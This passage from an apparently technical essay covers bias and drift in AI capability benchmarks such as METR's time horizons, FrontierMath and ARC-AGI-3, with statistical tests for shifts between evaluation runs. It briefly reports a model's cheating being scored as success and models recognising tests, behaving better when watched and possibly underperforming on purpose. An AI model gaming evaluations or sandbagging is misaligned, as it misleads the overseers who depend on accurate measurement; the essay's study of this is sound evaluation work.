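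A cleaner test of exposure compares public and secret tasks of the same kind. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, allows this comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, has access to some of the problems and solutions but not others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI holds and 55% of those it doesn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. But with 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the ten-point gap on the easier tiers has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +25 points, so exposure could still give a substantial advantage.

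Faulty tasks usually bias scores downwards, because correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar.

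The size of the rise is harder to establish. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, says that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The Decoder, a news site, gives about 75% for the new version. The old score corresponds to 17 of the 48 non-public problems. Epoch removed seven of these and corrected 12. Even if the model kept all 17 successes and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Both reported scores are higher, which suggests that something else also contributed, such as luck or a different setting. To isolate the effect of the corrections, Epoch would have to publish old and new scores from the same run.

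Task selection also includes choosing among valid tasks, and some of these choices matter little. METR found that dropping its very short tasks, or weighting all tasks equally regardless of family size, changed time horizons by less than 10%.

### Scoring

The scoring rule can have a larger effect than anything else. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, for example, added more than 4.6 doublings. Smaller scoring faults can be hard to notice because they look like failures of the model. When METR (2026) tried two new scaffolds, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading attempts at tasks where the new scaffolds did much worse than the old ones. Without that check, the error would have looked like an effect of the scaffolds.

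Technical failures create another downward bias. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch marked a problem as wrong if connection errors still prevented Gemini 3 Pro from finishing it after at least ten retries. This happened on three of the 48 problems in the hardest tier. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. For Grok 4, which scored 2%, errors affected eight of the 48. Publishing these counts, as Epoch did, lets readers calculate the largest possible bias.

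### Scaffold and token budget

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules by playing. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

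| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort as well as different harnesses. At equal effort, the harness adds 36 to 80 points, so no single correction converts one score into the other. The difference is a bias if the target is the model's best performance, but not if the target is performance with the same minimal tools.

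Mixing the harnesses badly distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined why Sol did so badly. It explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI published only the combined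 effect, so outsiders can't tell how much each setting contributed.

METR found much less sensitivity to the scaffold on its own tasks. Its usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has the model rate them before choosing one. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is significant.

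The two findings are compatible. All four of METR's scaffolds are workable for long programming tasks, whereas the Standard harness removes memory that OpenAI's models normally have. A scaffold probably matters most when it removes something a model has learned to rely on. Preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR's test doesn't show that scaffolds are interchangeable. If so, using one scaffold for both models would favour one of them.

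A token budget, which limits how much text a model may process, biases results downwards when it is too small. METR worried that this had happened in its Claude Code test, so it repeated the test with 32 million tokens instead of eight million, but the horizon barely changed. Epoch found that models were running out of tokens on FrontierMath and raised its budget tenfold in November 2025. It then retested only some recent, high-performing models. The other models' scores still reflect the smaller budget, which may exaggerate the progress from them to newer models.

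### Recognition of tests

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models are typically aware when they are being tested and behave better as a result. It warns that capable models may also moderate their performance when an evaluator measures their abilities. Deliberate underperformance would bias capability estimates downwards. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

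Failing to recognise a test can also lower a model's score. In METR's Codex trial, GPT-5 often ended its work by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR suspected that the lack of dialogue was unfamiliar to the model and might have hurt its performance.

METR doesn't say how large either effect is. To measure one, an evaluator would need two versions of the same tasks, one recognisable as a test and one indistinguishable from ordinary use. METR is exploring realistic simulations but isn't sure they are feasible. Until someone measures the effect, evaluators have to use their judgement about its size, which may well grow as models get better at recognising tests.

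### The sizes on one scale

The table converts the shifts in METR's 50% horizons into doublings. A negative number means that the change lowers the horizon.

| Change of procedure | Shift in doublings |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on steep curves | Down to −0.32 for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Down to −0.62 for recent models |
| Correct for noise in task times | About −0.5 for the strongest models, with a plausible range of −1.3 to 0 |
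| Cap task times at eight hours | −0.15 to −0.23 for recent models |
| Use private tasks only | −0.74 for Opus 4.6, within about ±0.15 for most others |
| Change the weighting or drop very short tasks | Less than 0.15 either way |
| Count cheating as success | More than +4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Switch to the developer's own scaffold | No significant difference for two models |
| Quadruple the token budget | Close to 0 for Opus 4.5 |
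| Move from the first suite to version 1.1 | −0.44 to +0.46 for three models, from the comparison below |

METR observes that reasonable analysis choices generally produce estimates within its published confidence intervals. The corrected estimates for Opus 4.6 do stay within its interval of 5 to 66 hours, but nearly all of them fall between 5 and 12 hours. The errors in the analysis therefore look more like an upward bias for the strongest models than extra noise around a correct estimate.

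### Changing one thing at a time

When an evaluator changes two parts of a procedure at once, the difference between the old and new results combines the effects of both changes. The evaluator can separate these effects with a crossed design, testing the same model under every combination of the old and new parts.

METR had to deal with this in January 2026, when it introduced version 1.1 of its suite and also moved from Vivaria, the software platform it had built for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. METR measured three models under all four combinations:

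| 50% horizon in minutes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old suite, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New suite, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New suite, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

Each column contains two estimates of the effect of the new suite, one for each platform. The natural summary is their average in doublings:

suite effect = ½ [log₂(new suite, Vivaria / old suite, Vivaria) + log₂(new suite, Inspect / old suite, Inspect)]

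For o3, this is ½ [log₂(116/94) + log₂(119/78)], or ½ (0.30 + 0.61), which is 0.46 doublings. The new suite therefore multiplies o3's horizon by about 1.37. The same calculation across the platforms gives −0.12 doublings for the move to Inspect, a factor of 0.92. Applied to all three models, the method gives:

| Model | Effect of new suite | Effect of new platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.44 (×0.74) | −0.44 (×0.74) | −0.88 (×0.54) |
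| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.02 (×0.98) | +0.05 (×1.04) | +0.03 (×1.02) |
| o3 | +0.46 (×1.37) | −0.12 (×0.92) | +0.34 (×1.27) |

The new suite's average effect across the three models is almost exactly zero, so correcting old results by that average would leave them almost unchanged. The results for two of the three models would then be wrong by nearly half a doubling. Bias can clearly differ by model, so the simple version of the measurement equation, with one b for the whole run, doesn't fit here.

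The suite effects also rise with capability across the three models. That is too few models to establish a pattern, but the rise is consistent with METR's wider re-estimates, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. Drift of this kind changes individual models' estimates and also makes the trend steeper.

The individual numbers are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. METR rounded the new-suite results to whole minutes, so either of GPT-4o's effects could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.6. The two estimates behind an average can also disagree. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old suite but raised it by 3% on the new one. The platform's effect could depend on the tasks (an interaction), or the difference could be due to luck in the attempts. Repeating one or two of the combinations would show how much results vary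 when nothing has changed.

METR's published intervals are too wide to settle this, since both platforms used the same tasks. METR instead ran a paired t-test, which compares a model's success rates task by task and asks whether the average difference could be chance. It did this for five models on the old suite:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Shift in doublings | Significant difference in average score? |
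|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −0.62 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +0.08 | No |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −0.27 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +0.43 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −0.10 | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved further than o3's, but only o3's difference was significant. The test weights every task equally, whereas a strong model's horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. A change in scores on those tasks can move the horizon a lot with little effect on the average score. Evaluators who care about horizons should also bootstrap the difference between a model's horizons under the two procedures, as they would to compare two models.

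Each of METR's two factors combines several smaller changes. The move from Vivaria to Inspect also changed the scaffold and prompts, which METR thinks may explain why GPT-4o and o3 did better under Vivaria. The new suite added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and left 102 unchanged. For 13 of the updated tasks, only the human completion time changed. METR could, without running any new attempts, refit the horizons on the 102 unchanged tasks and then add the other groups one at a time to find out which caused the shift.

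Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since seven parts with two versions each make 128 combinations. Changing one part at a time takes only eight measurements, including the original, but can't detect interactions. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of the changes that need only recalculation, and to run new attempts only for pairs of changes that are likely to interact, such as scaffold and token budget. The test models should range from weak to strong, because several of the biases above depend on capability.

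### The change record

People who later use the scores can separate drift from progress only if the evaluator records what changed. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publication, which Fortune discovered by comparing archived copies. One rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift shortly before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

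Epoch's log for the first version of FrontierMath is a good example to follow. Each entry has a date and nearly always a new version number, and in the important ones Epoch explains which results it recalculated. The table uses the entry of 23 January 2026 to show what a record should contain. The rows on the target and on the shift for each model go beyond what Epoch published.

| Item | Example |
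|---|---|
| Date and version | 23 January 2026, version 1.1.4 |
| Part of the procedure | Scoring of one problem and wording of another, both in the hardest tier |
| Reason | Errors that had affected earlier scores |
| Stored answers scored again | Existing answers to the problem with faulty scoring |
| New attempts | The reworded problem only, for every model that had scored over 10% |
| Results left alone | Models at or below 10% on the reworded problem |
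| Correction or new target | Correction, since the intended questions stayed the same |
| Shift for each model | At most 2.1 percentage points per problem, with old and new scores side by side |
| Changes made at the same time | Corrected wording of one public problem, which doesn't count towards these scores |

For a time horizon, evaluators should report the shift in doublings, with its standard error and a separate value for each model tested under both procedures. They should keep the old code, task versions, prompts and individual attempts, because model developers withdraw old models, which then cannot be tested under the new procedure.

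## Testing whether a new result conflicts with an earlier interval

Published results rarely include the side-by-side measurements of a crossed design. A reader usually has only two figures for the same model, each with an interval, and wants to know whether the measurement bias changed between the two runs. The common check of whether the new figure lies inside the old 95% interval is unreliable, because the interval is meant to contain the true value, while the new figure is another estimate with its own sampling error. People therefore can't safely conclude that the old interval was wrong if the new figure lies outside it, or that the two runs agree if it lies inside.

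### How often a repeat lands inside

Suppose an evaluator measures the same model twice without bias, using fresh tasks each time, and both estimates have standard deviation s. The 95% interval from the first run is y₁ ± 1.96s, so the second estimate falls inside it if the two estimates differ by less than 1.96s.

The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. The second estimate falls inside the first interval if it differs from the first estimate by less than 1.96s, which is 1.96/1.41 = 1.39 standard deviations of the difference. For a normal distribution, this happens 83.4% of the time, so about one repeat in six falls outside the first interval by chance alone.

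Many scientists misjudge how often a repeat result will fall inside an earlier interval. *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) describes a survey that asked authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to mark where repeat results might fall around a published interval. Most of them seemed to expect about 95% to land inside.

The 83% is an average over many possible first intervals. If the first estimate is exactly right, 95% of repeats land inside its interval, but only half do if the estimate is off by 1.96 standard deviations, which puts the true value at the interval's edge. Cumming gives a median of 89.6%, which is higher than the average because a few badly placed intervals pull the average down.

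The share also depends on the precision of the second run. If its standard deviation is twice that of the first, only 62% of repeats land inside. An interval that contains the next independent result 95% of the time has to allow for both errors:

y₁ ± 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

A prediction interval gives the range in which a new run's result is likely to fall, allowing for noise in both the earlier run and the new one. If each run has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the 95% prediction interval extends 1.39 doublings each way, compared with 0.98 for the 95% confidence interval.

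### The test

To test for a conflict, divide the difference between the results by its standard error:

z = (y₂ − y₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂)

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the sampling error in the two runs, in doublings, and r is the correlation between those errors. If the runs share tasks, an easy draw of tasks raises both results, so r is positive and the difference between the results varies less. Without drift, z falls beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. When only a 95% interval is available for a run, its standard deviation is roughly the interval's width in doublings divided by 3.92.

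National statistical offices face the same problem when they compare unemployment in two surveys that share some respondents. Wood explains in *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators* that to judge a measured change, they need the covariance between the two estimates (r·s₁·s₂ in the formula above), which depends heavily on how much the samples overlap.

The table shows how much r matters when both runs have a standard deviation of half a doubling.

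| r | Standard error of the difference | Chance that a repeat lands inside the old interval, with no drift | Smallest significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 83% | 1.39 doublings (×2.6) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.98 (×2.0) |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 99% | 0.76 (×1.7) |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | Over 99.9% | 0.44 (×1.4) |

When the two runs are equally precise, the common check is exactly right at r = 0.5. It flags too many conflicts when r is lower and misses real ones when r is higher. When the runs differ in precision, the threshold is r = s₂/(2s₁).

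If two estimates are independent and the 95% interval around one contains the other, the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations. Overlap between the intervals alone does not show whether the difference is significant. The guide gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the difference between the estimates is significant (P = 0.03). The rule does not hold when the runs share tasks, because a new estimate well inside the old interval can then differ significantly from the old one.

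### METR's two suites

METR's move from its first suite to version 1.1 is a good test case. The update added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched to a new platform. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR's published table has both the old and new estimates for seven models. The last three columns below are calculated from that table.

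| Model | First suite, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Shift in doublings | z if r = 0 | z if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +0.63 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +0.23 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +0.36 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
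| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −1.24 | −1.6 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −0.63 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

Both sets of results predate the curve-fitting correction of March 2026, so it didn't contribute to the shift. The values for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a few minutes from those in the platform comparison that METR published separately in the same announcement.

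Only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a new value outside its old interval. The test for that model goes as follows:

1. The difference is log₂(3.6/8.5), or −1.24 doublings.
2. The old interval is log₂(16.1/4.0) = 2.01 doublings wide, so s₁ is 2.01/3.92 = 0.51. The new one is 2.23 doublings wide, so s₂ is 0.57.
3. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.51² + 0.57²) = 0.77, and z would be −1.6. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.
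4. If r is 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.42 and z is −2.9. The probability is then about 0.3%.

The two numbers are unremarkable under one assumption but strong evidence of drift under the other. The result is significant at the 5% level when r is above about 0.32.

A significant result shows that the two runs differ by more than sampling error can explain, but not which run is biased or whether the old interval missed the true value. The first suite may have overestimated GPT-4's capability, version 1.1 may underestimate it, or both runs may be wrong. If the evaluator also changed the target between runs, the shift may not be a bias.

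### Why shared tasks change the reading

METR's two suites share most of their tasks, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent results would be. If the first suite happened to contain tasks that suit a model unusually well, version 1.1 contains most of them too, and the second result repeats the error. Averaging two equally precise results reduces the standard error by 29% if they are independent, but by only 8% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.7, so the second result adds little information about the true horizon.

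A difference between two results is stronger evidence of a conflict when the runs share tasks. The shared tasks can't explain the difference unless something about them changed, such as the scaffold or the human times. The only remaining random sources of difference are luck in the attempts and the choice of tasks that the runs don't share.

METR's warning about the overlap concerns the growth rate. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the first suite, with an interval from 129 to 211, and every 131 days on version 1.1, with an interval from 107 to 161. METR's finding that the new value falls within the old interval, which it does narrowly, is weak evidence that the trend stayed the same. Applied to the logarithms of the two doubling times, the test gives an absolute z of 1.4 if the estimates are independent and 2.6 if their correlation r is 0.7. The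 difference is significant once r exceeds about 0.47. This comparison is rough because the two trends don't use exactly the same models.

### Estimating r

An evaluator with only summary figures can estimate r from the amount of overlap. Statistics Sweden's labour force survey keeps seven-eighths of its sample from one quarter to the next. Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist (2011), in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design*, multiply that share by the correlation between the same people's answers in the two quarters. For two task suites of different sizes, the equivalent is:

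r ≈ ρ × m / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks in the first and second runs, m is the number of tasks in both, and ρ is the correlation between a model's success rates on the same task in the two runs. The formula treats the time horizon as an average over tasks, which is only roughly true.

METR's two suites have 170 and 228 tasks. If we count only the 102 unchanged tasks, r is 0.52ρ. If we count all 155 tasks that METR carried over, including the revised ones, r is 0.79ρ. With a ρ of 0.9, which is a guess, r is between about 0.47 and 0.71, and the absolute value of z for the November 2023 GPT-4 is between 2.2 and 3.0. An r of 0.7 is therefore possible but near the top of the range.

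The relevant overlap also differs by model, since each model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near its limit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even if all 14 remained unchanged, r could be at most √(14/31), or 0.67, for a model whose horizon depended only on tasks that long.

Guessing r too high is dangerous because it understates the variance of the change. In a simulation based on the Swedish survey, Andersson and colleagues found that a simple method estimated r as 0.75 when the correct value was 0.69. This small error made the variance 21% too low and reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals to 92%. The problem gets worse as r approaches 1. For GPT-4, raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase z from 2.9 to 5.0 without any new evidence.

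A better method is to resample the same tasks in both runs. METR's published intervals can't supply r, but its public data include the results from both suites. The procedure is a small change to METR's bootstrap:

1. List every task family that appears in either suite, with the model's attempts from both runs.
2. Draw families at random with replacement. If a family is in both suites, use it in both runs each time it comes up.
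3. Draw tasks within each chosen family in the same way, keeping the two runs' results for a shared task together.
4. Draw attempts separately for each run, since the luck of one attempt has no bearing on another.
5. Refit both curves and record the two horizons and their difference in doublings.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times. The correlation between the two sets of log horizons is r, and the standard deviation of the differences is the standard error for the test.

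The last step makes r unnecessary for the test itself, because the bootstrap gives the standard error of the difference directly. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences also give an interval for the shift, and that interval can be asymmetric. This helps with the strongest models, for which dividing an interval's width by 3.92 approximates the standard error poorly.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, uses the same principle to compare related models. It resamples questions 5,000 times and keeps both models' scores for each question together.

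Even when two procedures differ only in the judge, their errors may be far from perfectly correlated. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) compares two AI judges that scored identical inputs. The standard error of the difference between their results was typically 0.45 times what it would have been for independent estimates. If the judges were equally precise, the correlation r between their errors was about 0.8.

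### Comparing the runs task by task

When both runs include the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them without estimating r. For each shared task, the evaluator subtracts the old success rate from the new one. The average of these differences is then divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes software that does this for pairs of models, and the calculation is the same for one model in two runs.

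Pairing the results by task can greatly reduce the standard error. Suppose a model attempts 100 shared tasks six times in each run. It always succeeds on 42, always fails on 42 and has an even chance on the other 16. If the evaluator treats the runs as using separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 percentage points, because the tasks vary so much in difficulty. The paired comparison removes that variation and leaves only the chance variation on the 16 uncertain tasks, so the standard error is 1.2 points. The smallest significant change therefore falls from about 13 points to just over two.

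*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of error for comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the analysis ignores pairing, a model that scores about 50% must beat another by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. More attempts should help at least as much when the same model appears in both runs, because variation between attempts is the only random error left on unchanged tasks.

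If related tasks tend to shift together, the comparison should be between task families, not individual tasks. Treating sixteen variants of one crossword puzzle as independent evidence makes the standard error too small. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated groups of related questions and found that the correct standard error of a model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the grouping.

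METR compared its old and new platforms for each of five models, then for each task across those models. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, but scores were higher on the old platform for 51 tasks and on the new one for 31. METR attributes that imbalance mainly to GPT-4o and o3, the two models that did significantly better on the old platform, and found nothing systematic in the tasks with the most extreme differences. With only five models, the test for each task has little statistical power, so it is most useful for choosing which tasks to read through.

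A task-by-task test covers only the shared tasks, so it can detect the effect of a new scaffold or scoring rule but not the effect of adding 73 tasks from a different distribution. To test for the effect of the added tasks, the evaluator has to refit the horizons and use the bootstrap. A test for conflict doesn't show how to convert results between the suites.

### Testing several models at once

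The November 2023 GPT-4 stands out because it had the largest shift of the seven models, but with enough models, one will show a large shift by chance. If METR had used fresh tasks and the new estimates were as precise as the old ones, we would expect about 1.2 of the seven new values to fall outside their old intervals even with no drift, so a single miss would have been ordinary. If the errors in the old and new estimates have a correlation of r = 0.7, the expected number is only 0.08.

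The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction lowered that rate to 4%. On real data, with six models and 15 pairs, the correction reduced the number of significant differences from five to three.

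For METR's seven models, the threshold becomes 0.05/7, or about 0.7% (z = 2.69). The November 2023 GPT-4 result is significant only if r is at least 0.64. Holm's method, a slightly more powerful variant, applies that threshold to the smallest P value, 0.05/6 to the next smallest, and so on until a result isn't significant. It would lead to the same conclusion here because the GPT-4 result has the smallest P value and the others aren't close to significance.

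Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test and examining individual models only if it is significant. For shifts between two runs, the overall test could use:

Q = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

where d is the list of shifts and V holds their variances and covariances. If no model's bias has changed, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are models. When the shifts are independent of each other, Q is simply the sum of the squared z values. For METR's seven models, that sum is 4.6 if r is 0 and 15.3 if r is 0.7, while the 5% threshold is 14.1.

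The shifts aren't fully independent, though. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 depend on many of the same short tasks, so their falls are partly the same evidence. To estimate V properly, the evaluator should draw one set of tasks in each bootstrap round and use it for every model in both runs.

Current evidence suggests that the new suite lowered the November 2023 GPT-4's horizon by more than chance would explain. This result depends on an r that METR hasn't published, and it is barely significant after correction for seven tests. The March 2023 version gives some support, because its horizon also fell. METR measured that version on the old platform both times, so the move to the new platform can't have caused its drop.

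### When the test finds nothing

Six of METR's seven models show no significant shift even if r is 0.7. The new procedure may still have changed the bias, since the test would miss many changes that matter. Suppose the bias changes by half a doubling, enough to multiply every horizon by 1.4, and each run has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The test then detects the change 11% of the time with fresh tasks, 25% if r is 0.7 and 61% if r is 0.9.

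Evaluators should therefore report an interval for the shift, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two estimates are only 11% apart, but with r at 0.7 the interval for the shift runs from −1.1 to +1.4 doublings, so the change of procedure could have halved the model's measured horizon or more than doubled it. For GPT-5, the interval runs from −0.2 to +1.4, so a substantial upward shift is quite plausible. Neither shift is significantly different from zero, but setting both to zero would discard most of the information the data provide about GPT-5.

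Several weak results in the same direction can also be stronger evidence when combined. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of five studies that each have a P value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but together they give a P value of 0.01 if they are independent.

To claim that two runs agree, an evaluator should first decide how much drift would be harmless, then check that the whole interval for the shift lies within that margin. For a margin of 0.3 doublings, the standard error of the difference must be about 0.15 or less. None of METR's seven comparisons comes close to that precision. Even with r at 0.7, the smallest standard error is 0.32, for Claude Opus 4. If each run has a standard deviation of half a doubling, reaching 0.15 requires an r of about 0.95, which would take almost identical tasks and enough attempts to average out most of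 the luck.

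## Putting runs on one scale through repeated models and tasks

A conflict between two runs shows that the measurement changed. To keep using the older results, an evaluator must also convert them, based on something that both runs include.

Suppose one run puts its best model at one hour, and a later run with entirely new tasks puts a newer model at four hours. The newer model may be two doublings more capable, one doubling more capable with the other due to drift, or no more capable at all. In the measurement equation, adding any number to the second run's bias and subtracting it from the true log capability of every model in that run leaves the predicted results unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More attempts or more models in the second run don't help, because they only make its results more precise relative to each other.

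Evaluators can include anchors, which are models or tasks that appear unchanged in both runs, and use them to convert scores from one run to the scale of the other. This is called linking. It is a better solution than assuming a steady trend, which would settle the question but leave the evaluator unable to use the results to test the trend.

### Choosing anchors

A model that appears in both runs has the same capability in each, so any shift in its score beyond sampling error is drift, whatever the cause. Repeated tasks are less useful because they show how new models compare with old ones only if the scaffold and scoring also stay the same. If an evaluator introduces a new scaffold and new models together, either could explain higher success on the shared tasks. An evaluator who changes the scaffold therefore needs repeated models, but repeated tasks are enough for one who only replaces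 some tasks.

Anchors should cover the whole range of ability, because drift often differs between weak and strong models. An anchor task also gives little information about models that always pass or always fail it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points on Epoch's capability scale. On WeirdML, the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply but is less useful for other models, so a set of anchor tasks needs many levels of difficulty.

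Seven models have published horizons on both of METR's suites, which is a fairly thin set. None of the seven has a horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes on the first suite. All of them come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can't reveal a drift that affects only other developers' models.

Evaluators also have to collect anchors before developers withdraw the old models. METR used its old platform to run its new tasks on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview while it still could. It didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

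### Two conversions for METR's suites

The simplest conversion adds the same constant to every old log horizon. For the seven pairs, the average shift is −0.06 doublings, so this conversion multiplies every old horizon by 0.96. The average is close to zero because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancel. On average, the horizons of the five stronger models rose by 0.30 doublings, and those of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 0.93.

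A straight line allows the shift to depend on ability. The least-squares line through the seven pairs, with horizons in minutes, is:

log₂(new horizon) = 1.26 × log₂(old horizon) − 1.53

The line leaves a horizon of about an hour unchanged, lowers shorter ones and raises longer ones. For GPT-5, the old horizon of 138 minutes has a base-2 logarithm of 7.11, which the line converts to 7.43, or 173 minutes.

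| Model | Measured on version 1.1 (minutes) | Constant shift | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 278 | 439 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 133 | 173 |
| o3 | 121 | 90 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 83 | 95 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Typical error, in doublings | | 0.60 | 0.32 |

GPT-4o, which isn't among the seven, provides a small check. In its platform comparison, METR estimated GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes on the old suite and platform and 5 minutes on the new ones. The line converts the 9.2 minutes to 5.7 minutes on the new suite and platform.

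The slope is much less certain than this success suggests. A line fitted to the five stronger models alone has a slope of only 1.03. The steeper slope comes from the difference between those models and the two versions of GPT-4, which share some of their error. A conversion that raises strong models by 0.30 doublings and lowers weak ones by 0.93 fits the seven pairs even better than the line, with a typical error of 0.23 doublings. With no anchor between 8.5 and 56 minutes, the data can't distinguish a gradual change in the shift from a step.

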